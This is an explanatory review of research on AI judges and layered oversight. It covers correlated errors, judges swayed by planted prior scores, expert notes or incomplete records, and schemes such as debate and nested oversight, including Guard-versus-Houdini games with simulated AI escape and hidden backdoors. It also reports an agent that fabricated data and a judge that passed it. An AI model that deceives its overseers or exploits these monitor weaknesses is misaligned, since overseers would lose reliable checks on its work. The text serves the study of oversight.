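Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, contain errors. That figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys. Both leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* use MMLU questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that such errors also pass unchanged into newer tests built from older ones.

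In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined the most extreme cases of agreement among 37 models on a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such questions exceptional. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, but on most of these they agreed less on which wrong answer to choose.

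The same doubt applies to Jev's confident errors. Seventy-two of those items had several raters each, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. Some of the verdicts that the AI judges repeated may therefore be reasonable opinions that differed from the average rater's.

Shared errors still appear in tests that don't use labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. In the worst case, this test proved that at least 11 per cent of the claims two models jointly accepted were false. With labels, the figure was as high as 37 per cent. The test can't detect the more worrying case in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

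### From one judge to nine

The beta-binomial jury model describes how much a panel gains from extra members when some cases are harder than others. All judges have the same chance of getting a given case right, and that chance varies across cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Once the case is fixed, the judges work independently. The model's only parameters are the judges' average accuracy *p*, which is the share of cases a judge gets right (not the share of errors a checker misses), and the correlation *ρ* between their errors. Every case is equally hard when *ρ* is 0, and all the judges succeed or fail together when *ρ* is 1.

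The distribution has parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1. If the first *k* judges are all right about a case, the next is right with probability (*ps* + *k*) / (*s* + *k*).

Suppose nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.7 between them. If the first is right, the case is probably easy, so the second is right with probability 0.94. If both are right, the third is right with probability 0.96, and so on. But if the first is wrong, the case is probably hard, so the second is wrong with probability 0.76, and if both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 0.86. Multiplying these probabilities for all nine judges gives a 65.9 per cent chance that all are right and an 8.8 per cent chance that all are wrong. Similar calculations for split panels show how often a majority is right.

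| Number of judges | Majority right, correlation 0.7 | Majority right, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| 9 | 80.8% | 98.0% |

Eight extra judges add less than one percentage point.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for repeated runs of one model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of repeated runs of a MiniMax model, and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, increasing the votes from one to five raised accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. On the same test, the beta-binomial model typically predicted the juries' accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8. The comparison favours the beta-binomial model somewhat, because the researchers estimated the correlation from the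 juries' own votes.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, calculate the effective number of independent votes as *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) for *K* votes with correlation *ρ*. This number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many times someone asks the model. In their main test, ten answers from one model contained as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent answers.

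Using different models as reviewers helps only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent.

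The beta-binomial model fits this panel well too. Given the judges' average accuracy of 67.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.39, it predicts that all nine will be right on 29 per cent of items, all nine wrong on 5 per cent, and a majority right on 71 per cent. Kohli found 29, 5 and 72 per cent.

Ambiguous items explain only part of the correlation between the judges' errors. A hundred people had labelled each item, and even where at least 80 of them agreed, the nine model judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Ten human labels drawn at random from the same data were equivalent to 5.8, so people seem to share fewer errors than these models do, at least on this task.

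For the thicker melanomas, the same model gives a correlation of about 0.44 between pathologists. This estimate is rough, since the data are compatible with anything from about 0.1 upwards, but it suggests that a blind second reader would miss about 60 per cent of the first reader's errors.

### Requiring every judge to agree

An organisation that worries most about approving bad work may require unanimous approval, so that one objection stops an output. This protects against errors that at least one judge can see, but each new judge also adds another chance of a false alarm. The next table shows the results for the judges from the worked example, assuming that each alone approves 20 of 100 flawed outputs and 80 of 100 sound ones.

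| Judges who must all approve | Flawed approved, correlation 0.7 | Sound approved, correlation 0.7 | Flawed approved, independent | Sound approved, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 13 | 73 | 1 | 51 |
| 9 | 9 | 66 | 0 | 13 |

If a single objection is enough to reject an output, nine independent judges would stop practically every flawed output but also reject 87 of every 100 sound ones. If the judges' errors are correlated, more flawed outputs get through, but fewer sound ones are rejected because the judges tend to raise false alarms about the same outputs.

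Whether to require unanimous approval depends on how common flaws are and what happens to rejected work. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, replacing one judge with nine correlated judges who must all approve prevents 11 bad approvals but wrongly rejects 127 more sound outputs. That may be worthwhile if a person can quickly recheck the rejections and a bad approval could corrupt a company's accounts.

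In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested committees of AI models that approved a database query only if every member did. Six AI models wrote the 492 queries. Each query was labelled correct or incorrect by running it on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a query written by a person, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60 per cent of the incorrect ones. Committees of four or five approved few incorrect queries but also fewer correct ones. Committees of the same size also differed considerably, depending on which models they included and which model had written the query.

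A unanimous verdict is better evidence than a split one. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, while the majority was wrong on 36.9 per cent of the rest. But if the judges had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only roughly 0.02 per cent of the time, about 450 times less often. An organisation that sends only disputed items to a person would never check the 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

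## What AI judges do when shown an earlier verdict

The AI committees in Ullah and Serwadda's test voted without seeing one another's answers. In working systems, the second judge often sees the first one's verdict, sometimes only because nobody removed it from the prompt. A language model computes its answer from everything in its prompt, so an earlier verdict left there can affect the next one.

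Suppose a company uses one model to write product descriptions and another to score them out of 5. A description that scores 3 is rewritten, and the software sends the new version to the judge with the metadata "attempt 2, prior score 3". Another company might run a cheap classifier over its customers' messages and pass each label to a larger model to check. Others put many items through a single conversation because this costs less than starting a new one each time, so the judge's earlier answers are still in the prompt when it reaches the next item.

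### Failing scores and wrong labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how eight models respond to a prior score in the prompt's metadata. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but not outstanding texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Each model scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The first prompt had no metadata, the second identified the text as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a prior score. Running each combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings gave 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a valid score. The prior scores were random numbers below the pass mark of 4, so they contained no information about the texts, but the prompt did not disclose this.

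| Judge | Change in average score, full metadata against none | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The confidence interval for the change in score excludes zero for seven of the eight judges, though only barely for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, while those for the other kinds of text fell by about 0.3. The test included only five code reviews, so the smaller drop may not hold for other code reviews.

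Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of those 222 when it judged them without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3 per cent when it saw the wrong label. That drop is as large as if GPT-4.1 had copied the label in 48 per cent of cases and judged the rest without seeing it, which is close to the nuclear handbook's value for high dependence. But most of the misses were not caused by seeing the label, since GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as the classifier 66 per cent of the time even without seeing it.

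The classifier had been right about the other 219 cases, so the researchers attached a wrong label to each. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these cases correctly without a label. When shown the wrong labels, it switched to them in 17 of those 167 cases (10.2 per cent).

### Two instructions that might have helped

The researchers also tried adding two instructions to the prompt, on GPT-4.1 only. One told the judge to reason step by step through each criterion before deciding, and the other told it to ignore prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The numerical test used a single summary.

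| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the summary, without and with a failing prior score | 4.25 → 3.82 | 4.46 → 3.83 | 4.50 → 4.04 |
| Classifier's errors corrected, without and with its label | 21.6% → 11.3% | 36.9% → 22.5% | 29.7% → 22.5% |
| Accuracy on the other 219 cases, without and with a wrong label | 76.3% → 68.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 74.4% → 74.4% |
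| Correct judgments that switched to the wrong label | 17 of 167 | 20 of 149 | 7 of 163 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop in the summary's score from 0.43 points to 0.63. On the compliance cases, it helped GPT-4.1 correct the classifier's errors but made GPT-4.1 less accurate where the classifier had been right. It may simply have made GPT-4.1 disagree with the classifier more often.

The warning worked well on the compliance cases, where the wrong labels caused no net loss of accuracy, though seven judgments still switched. On the summary, the score still fell by 0.46 points, so the warning appears to have failed there, although it also raised the score when there was no metadata to disregard. The average with a failing prior score was now just above 4, so a company that cared only about whether the summary passed would have seen an improvement.

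The numerical test can't show whether a high earlier score would lead a judge to pass bad work. It included no generous prior scores, because in the workflow it imitates, a text that passes doesn't come back for another review. Some of the prohibited messages in the compliance test probably did carry the label "compliant", but Kapetanovic and colleagues report only the combined result.

In one creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 gave a text 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt identified it as a revision, and 4.36 with the full metadata, which added the attempt number and prior score. Part of the drop came from the word "revision", and the attempt number may have contributed too. The judges are also well behind the best current models.

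### Newer judges that can check for themselves

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026) tested newer models that had much better means of resisting a false verdict. Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's work on a task and tools to run code, query databases or search the web. The researchers knew from separate checks whether the agent had succeeded. They took the majority of three runs as each judge's verdict, then repeated the runs with a note in which a "domain expert" confidently gave the opposite verdict.

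| Judge | Right verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

Of the four models, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate without a note and the most easily swayed by one. Sonnet 4.6 may be easier to sway than its results suggest, because it was reviewing its own work in two of the five sets of tasks, and models tend to favour their own output.

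Like the skin-biopsy trial, this design exaggerates the harm an ordinary first layer would do. Because the note always contradicts a judge who is right three times in four, it is wrong three times in four, and few real first reviewers are wrong that often.

On four of the five sets of tasks, false approvals led judges to pass 5 to 34 per cent of the failed work they had caught without a note. False reports of failure had a larger effect on those sets, leading judges to reverse 28 to 61 per cent of their correct approvals. On the fifth set, fixing bugs in real software, false approvals had the larger effect, at 36 per cent against 21 per cent for false reports of failure.

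In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and acknowledged strong evidence of success, but still failed the agent, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify such reversals. In 67 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75 per cent of Opus 4.7's, the judge had stated the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The two smaller models more often stopped investigating too soon or invented a fault.

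The supposed source of a verdict also matters. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 read a note claiming that a piece of failed work contained every kind of error on a list, then marked which kinds the work contained. It marked 80 per cent of the errors it had previously left unmarked when the note was attributed to a domain expert, and 38 per cent when the note was attributed to another AI judge. Across the four judges, even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 8 per cent of correct verdicts, compared with 26 per cent for the expert's confident note.

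A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable worked better here than in the test on GPT-4.1's summary score. With the warning, the note overturned 5 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's right verdicts, down from 18 per cent, but it also corrected only 12 per cent of the wrong ones, down from 30 per cent. The warning seems to have made the judge discount the note without making it better at telling when the note was right.

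### A record with a gap in it

First layers also produce false approvals by omitting information. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges had the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents. In some runs, they also had a line from an official-looking record of which standards were still in force. The researchers had removed half the replacements from that record, so it listed 24 obsolete standards as current.

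| Judge | Caught without the record | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Gemini could evidently spot nearly all these errors, yet when shown the record, it passed 23 of the 24 answers without comment. This was partly because the reply form had no way to report a conflict between the record and the documents. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other three judges seldom or never did.

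Trusting the record helped the judges when it was complete. They caught nearly every obsolete citation, and most stopped objecting to older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. After the warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini again raised about as many of these false alarms as they had without any record. As with Sonnet 4.6, the warning moved them back towards their unaided judgment, including its mistakes. But a judge that follows the record whenever it has one adds little to a simple lookup.

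### Why judges question some verdicts and not others

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found the opposite imbalance from most of Brown's tasks. They asked 11 model configurations to check C or C++ code for security flaws, and gave them notes from an automatic code analyser. False notes that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models disputed these false alarms far more often, and sometimes became more accurate because they looked for the check and found it.

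Liu and Gao's false alarms concerned a particular check in a short piece of code. Brown's notes of failure were harder to refute because they mentioned only "some" unmet requirements, and a judge can nearly always find fault with a piece of work. One judge failed a research answer for citing a web page in a footnote without pasting the link, though it had let that pass when it saw no note. The software bugs in Brown's study are most like Liu and Gao's material, and there too the false approvals did more harm.

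Scores for code reviews barely moved in the test by Kapetanovic and colleagues. This may be because a failing score alerts the judge to a possible problem, and a comment about code may be easier to check than the quality of a short story. But the judges were scoring reviews of code, not the code itself, and nobody has tested this explanation.

### Explanations that fit the label

A company may not be able to tell what swayed an AI judge by reading its explanation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges changed their verdicts when researchers swapped labels stating an answer's source or date, but never mentioned the labels in their explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, 2026) tested six judges with a wider range of labels, including the writer's age and education. Some judges mentioned the labels when assessing factual answers, but verdicts on creative writing could shift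 considerably without any explanation mentioning them.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the same model had paraphrased both summaries, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. After the judges chose, the researchers told them that the labels were the wrong way round, and between 75 and 85 per cent of verdicts changed. When a judge first had to write notes with quotations and could not alter them afterwards, only 5 to 22 per cent of verdicts changed.

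That difference probably overstates what the notes achieved. With notes, the judges called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels, and swapping the labels gives little reason to change that verdict. Some verdicts may also have changed only because the judge answered again. The study gives no confidence intervals, and all five models are far smaller than the ones companies would use for important work.

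Its results on structured reasoning do resemble those of Kapetanovic and colleagues. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with extra words or made its tone more confident, judges that worked through a list of criteria were more easily swayed than judges that answered directly. The list gives a judge more ways to justify a preference, such as by giving a padded summary marks for completeness.

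Passing on the first reviewer's reasons along with the verdict may not help either. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and found that an ordinary plausible explanation shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion.

### Verdicts on other items

In the tests so far, the earlier verdict or label was about the item under review. When a judge works through a batch in one conversation, it sees its own verdicts on other items, which contain no direct information about the next one.

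Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 different random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those that came straight after an acceptance. At most 3.4 of the 6.4 points between them could come from the shuffling itself, because each proposal appears only once in each order, so the other 29 are slightly stronger on average after a weak one. Gemini was still more likely to accept after a rejection when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each proposal. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same effect, and for Claude it extended back three verdicts.

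These judges moved away from their previous verdict, whereas *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports that models moved towards earlier ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. Depending on the conversation, the earlier answers were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes" or evenly divided. The history changed a model's usual answer in 15.3 per cent of all comparisons and 29 per cent of those about code. Five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty. Models moved more than twice as far on items where they had wavered without any history.

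Temkit's published figures don't fit its conclusion that judgments drift towards the conversation's prevailing answer and that a history of "no" has the stronger effect. Temkit defines a bias score that is positive when a model moves towards the prevailing answer, but the score averages −0.113 after mostly "no" conversations. By that definition, the models said "no" about 11 percentage points less often. After mostly "yes" conversations, they said "yes" about 5 points more often.

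The results for code support this literal reading. In a fresh conversation, two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, gave "yes" a probability of 13 or 14 per cent. Both kinds of one-sided history raised that probability. After an evenly divided history, the models' bias scores were −0.30 and −0.45. Temkit interprets these scores as a move towards "no", but the probability of "yes" could not have fallen by 30 or 45 points because it started at 13 or 14 per cent.

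If the definition is right, every kind of history made the judges more lenient than a fresh start did, and a run of rejections had the largest effect. That would agree with Li and Ding. If the definition is wrong and Temkit's interpretation is right, the two studies conflict, perhaps because Li and Ding's judges sorted a fixed set of proposals they could compare with one another, while Temkit's judged each item by a general standard. *AMEL* is therefore better evidence that history changes verdicts than of the direction of the change.

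A judge could reasonably treat an earlier verdict on the same proposal differently from its own earlier verdicts on other proposals. If somebody has already failed this proposal, that is a reason to think it is bad. If the judge has just rejected a different and very weak proposal, an average one may look good beside it. The same judge could then follow an earlier verdict on the proposal it is judging, but lean in the opposite direction from its verdicts on the proposals before it.

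### Whether this is anchoring

In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates. Kapetanovic and colleagues found something like this when GPT-4.1 scored the summary: its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. On the creative-writing text, the size of the prior score made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 gave the score "5" a probability of 93 per cent without metadata, but gave "4" a probability of nearly 100 per cent when the metadata showed a prior score of either 1.0 or 3.9. It may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text had a problem, which would be closer to deference than to insufficient adjustment from a starting number.

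Much of what Brown and colleagues observed was also deference, and in some cases the judge wrote that it was deferring to the expert. However, the studies of hidden labels suggest some caution about taking a model's stated reasons at face value.

Some cases resemble selective search. In one, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge looked at the real tables, noticed the difference and rated the work 25 per cent complete. Given a false note that the work was finished, the judge saw the same tables listed but never opened them, and rated the work 95 per cent complete.

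A model could produce all these results for reasons that have no human counterpart. In its training text, a second score probably tends to be close to the first, so the model would predict a similar number. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to agree with whoever seems to be in charge. Neither cause requires the model to start from a number and adjust it too little. But people may also have learned from experience that second opinions usually match first ones, so the causes in models and people could overlap.

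To narrow this down, Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest replacing the prior score with an irrelevant number in an otherwise identical prompt. If a batch number of 2 lowered the scores as much as a prior score of 2, the judges would be reacting to the number itself, as people did with the wheel. If it had no effect, they would be treating the prior score as evidence.

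## How errors pass upward in layered AI oversight

Most of the judges in those tests reviewed work for whoever requested the review. A company may instead pass the judge's verdict to a second model, and the second model's verdict to a manager who signs it off. If the first judge approves work that contains an error, the error reaches two more reviewers, and both are told that the work has already passed a check.

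Companies build oversight in layers because people can't read everything that AI systems produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains that having an AI do a task keeps getting cheaper as computing does, but the cost of checking the result still depends on scarce human time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the same problem in large software projects, where neither the AI agent nor its reviewer inspects the whole system. The reviewer can use only the evidence that the surrounding system has recorded.

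Catalini and colleagues argue that having AI models check first and report upward creates false confidence, because the checkers can share blind spots with the models they check. Their argument is theoretical, so measuring the size of the problem requires experiments.

### What the upper layer receives

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed *iterated amplification* in 2018. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI assistant answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses it for harder questions. The person sees the answers to the smaller questions but usually not the work behind them.

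Splitting a question into subtasks can also hide the error. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI split questions and give people the subtasks it was least sure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on a small set of reading-comprehension questions but had no effect on three sets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect the subtasks covered what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

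*Recursive reward modelling*, from the same year, uses AI helpers to evaluate another AI's work. Someone judging an AI-written legal brief might get one helper's report on the citations and another's on the argument. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, often without seeing the source material. The judge may never learn of an error that neither side mentions. In *recursive self-critique*, a model criticises two answers, another criticises the critiques, and so on. In *tiered review*, junior agents handle the easy cases and send the rest to the tier above.

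| Scheme | What the upper layer receives | Likely cause of missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Answers to smaller questions | Incomplete records |
| Recursive reward modelling | The work itself and the AI helpers' evaluations | Anchoring and deference |
| Debate | Opposing arguments, sometimes with quotations | Steered attention |
| Recursive self-critique | The question, the answers and every earlier critique | Anchoring and shared blind spots |
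| Tiered review | The cases sent up, with the lower tiers' opinions | Incomplete records |

The last column is inferred from human institutions and from tests of single AI judges, not from a trial comparing the schemes.

Adding layers of review can't make up for missing evidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when every judge works only from text, later judges have no more information than earlier ones about whether an answer is invented. If an answer cites a court case and nobody looks it up, the fifth judge has no more evidence that the case exists than the first did. The proof concerns only the information available, so a more skilled judge could still notice something in the text that the others overlooked. It also doesn't cover a later judge who checks the original material.

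### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critique is easier to judge than the answer it criticises. They began with 32 Chinese graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. Some graduates answered the questions. Others read two answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At each further level, people read everything from the levels below.

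| Exam | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher | Majority of seven separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 57.0% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 85.9% |

The last column allows a fair comparison, because seven separate answers take about as much total effort as one complete chain. The chain did better, even though everyone in it could see the earlier verdicts. The theory of information cascades assumes that people pass on verdicts without their evidence, so this result doesn't contradict it. Here people also passed on their reasoning, and someone who reads a worked solution can find the wrong step in it.

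The same people then reviewed the work of two Qwen2.5 models on questions that the models answered better than the people did. In ten of twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they were reviewing, by 2 to 9 percentage points. A third level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of the four settings. Wen and colleagues had removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. This made the comparison more sensitive, but it excluded the errors reviewers are most likely to miss, since a model that always gets a question wrong never produces a correct answer for them to recognise.

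Chains of only AI models did much worse. Wen and colleagues grouped the results for two small models by whether each critic's two inputs were correct.

| Inputs to the critic | Gemma 2 9B, first critique | Gemma 2 9B, third level | Qwen2.5 14B, first critique | Qwen2.5 14B, third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
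| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When the inputs disagreed, the critics did about as well as picking one at random. When both were wrong, the third-level critics missed 97 to 99 per cent of the errors.

Hard questions alone probably don't explain this. Wen and colleagues used only questions that the same model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, so a fresh attempt would have succeeded roughly one time in ten or more, though this selection slightly overstates the rate. After reading two wrong answers, Qwen answered correctly about one time in a hundred. Both models are small and old, and a better critic may be less easily misled.

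### A chain in which every step must hold

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, developers trust the stronger model and use it to oversee a still stronger one. The layers are successive generations of models rather than repeated reviews of one output.

They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

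1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Several small steps can work better than one large one. Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard, and guarding is easier than escaping, which gives every Guard a 400-point advantage. In a single step, the Guard is still 400 points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time, so all four win 33 per cent of the time. With eight steps, the chance falls to 27 per cent because more Guards have to win.

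Engels and colleagues had models play four games, then estimated the best chain's chance of success with a general gap of 400 points. It was 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0 per cent in finding hidden backdoors in code, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia and 51.7 per cent in debate. The debate figure is less reassuring than it looks because a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin.

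Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. Nested oversight fails if any step fails, so it is safer when steps tend to succeed or fail together. In the four-step example, complete dependence would raise the chance of success from 33 to 76 per cent. Dependence makes repeated reviews less safe, by contrast, because they fail only if every reviewer misses the error, and that is more likely when reviewers tend to fail together.

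A different kind of dependence would weaken the chain. A Guard might approve a model with a flaw that the game doesn't count as a failure, and that model would then be a worse Guard at the next step than its rating suggests.

### Tiers in which the bottom decides what the top sees

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges AI agents in three tiers, like hospital staff, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the risk of a case, states its confidence and reasons, and says whether the case should go up a tier. A case can go up if any agent in the tier asks, but the tier above may send it back. Another agent then reads the original case, all the opinions and summaries of the discussions, and gives the final verdict.

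The system beat the other methods on four of five healthcare safety tests. It scored 62.0 per cent on a test of triage decisions, against 57.1 per cent for the next best method. Feedback from doctors raised its triage accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent in a separate study. These figures measure the whole system's performance, so they don't show how many of the first tier's errors the second tier corrected.

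Tests of the separate tiers suggest where errors get through. Removing the first tier did the most damage, but that tier contained three agents and the top tier only one. When Kim and colleagues put the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it, the system was almost as safe as with the strongest model in every tier. The reverse order was less safe. Companies that put a cheap model at the bottom and save the expensive one for escalated cases may therefore be using the less safe order.

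A top tier can't correct errors in cases that never reach it. Agents in this system mostly asked for a human when they were confident that the risk was high, so a person was unlikely to see a dangerous case that the agents had confidently rated as safe. The pathologists' selective second opinions had the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues planted agents that rated risks too low and resisted sending cases up, safety fell steadily as the number of planted agents grew, though more slowly than in two rival systems.

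### A second AI review, and a third

The easiest way to add a layer is to ask the same AI to look again. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) planted errors in synthetic documents and compared a single review with several rounds. The single review had an F1 score of 0.376, while the multi-round versions scored between 0.263 and 0.303. (F1 combines the share of real errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are real.) Extra rounds found a few more of the planted errors but added false alarms much faster. A model told to look again after it has listed what it could find may report problems that aren't there.

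False alarms make it harder for the next layer to find the real errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), about three-quarters of the problems that AI reviewers reported were false, whether the reviewer was the same model that had written the document or a different one. Reading only the findings marked "critical" would have helped, because about 56 per cent of those were real when the same model reviewed the document and 37 per cent were real when a different model did. However, serious errors made up a larger share of the different models' real findings.

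Detecting an error doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model answer 100 problems, a reviewer accept or reject each answer, and the first model revise the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected 85 per cent of the errors, the highest rate in the test. But the repair rate was only 15 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when the reviewer came from another model family. The model also rejected 35 per cent of its own correct answers, while the other reviewer rejected 2 per cent.

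The false rejections did little damage only because the model usually ignored them. Of 18 correct answers that the reviewer rejected, the model left 15 unchanged and made the other 3 wrong by revising them. A manager who saw only the detection rate would think this reviewer was excellent. These results come from one pair of models, and Tanveer describes the work as a pilot.

### The person at the top

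*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested what a human reviewer should see of an AI's work. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and a typical person 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

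Jain and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the uncertain sentences, and showed separate groups different parts of the AI's work. Unaided raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 61.5 per cent when it was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right and left it about the same, at 64.0 per cent, when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86 per cent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

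So the verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and they had least to add, but less accurate when it was wrong and their review was needed. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a simple debate, avoided the loss of accuracy, but it didn't help when the AI was right either. Perhaps people ignored the arguments, which were long.

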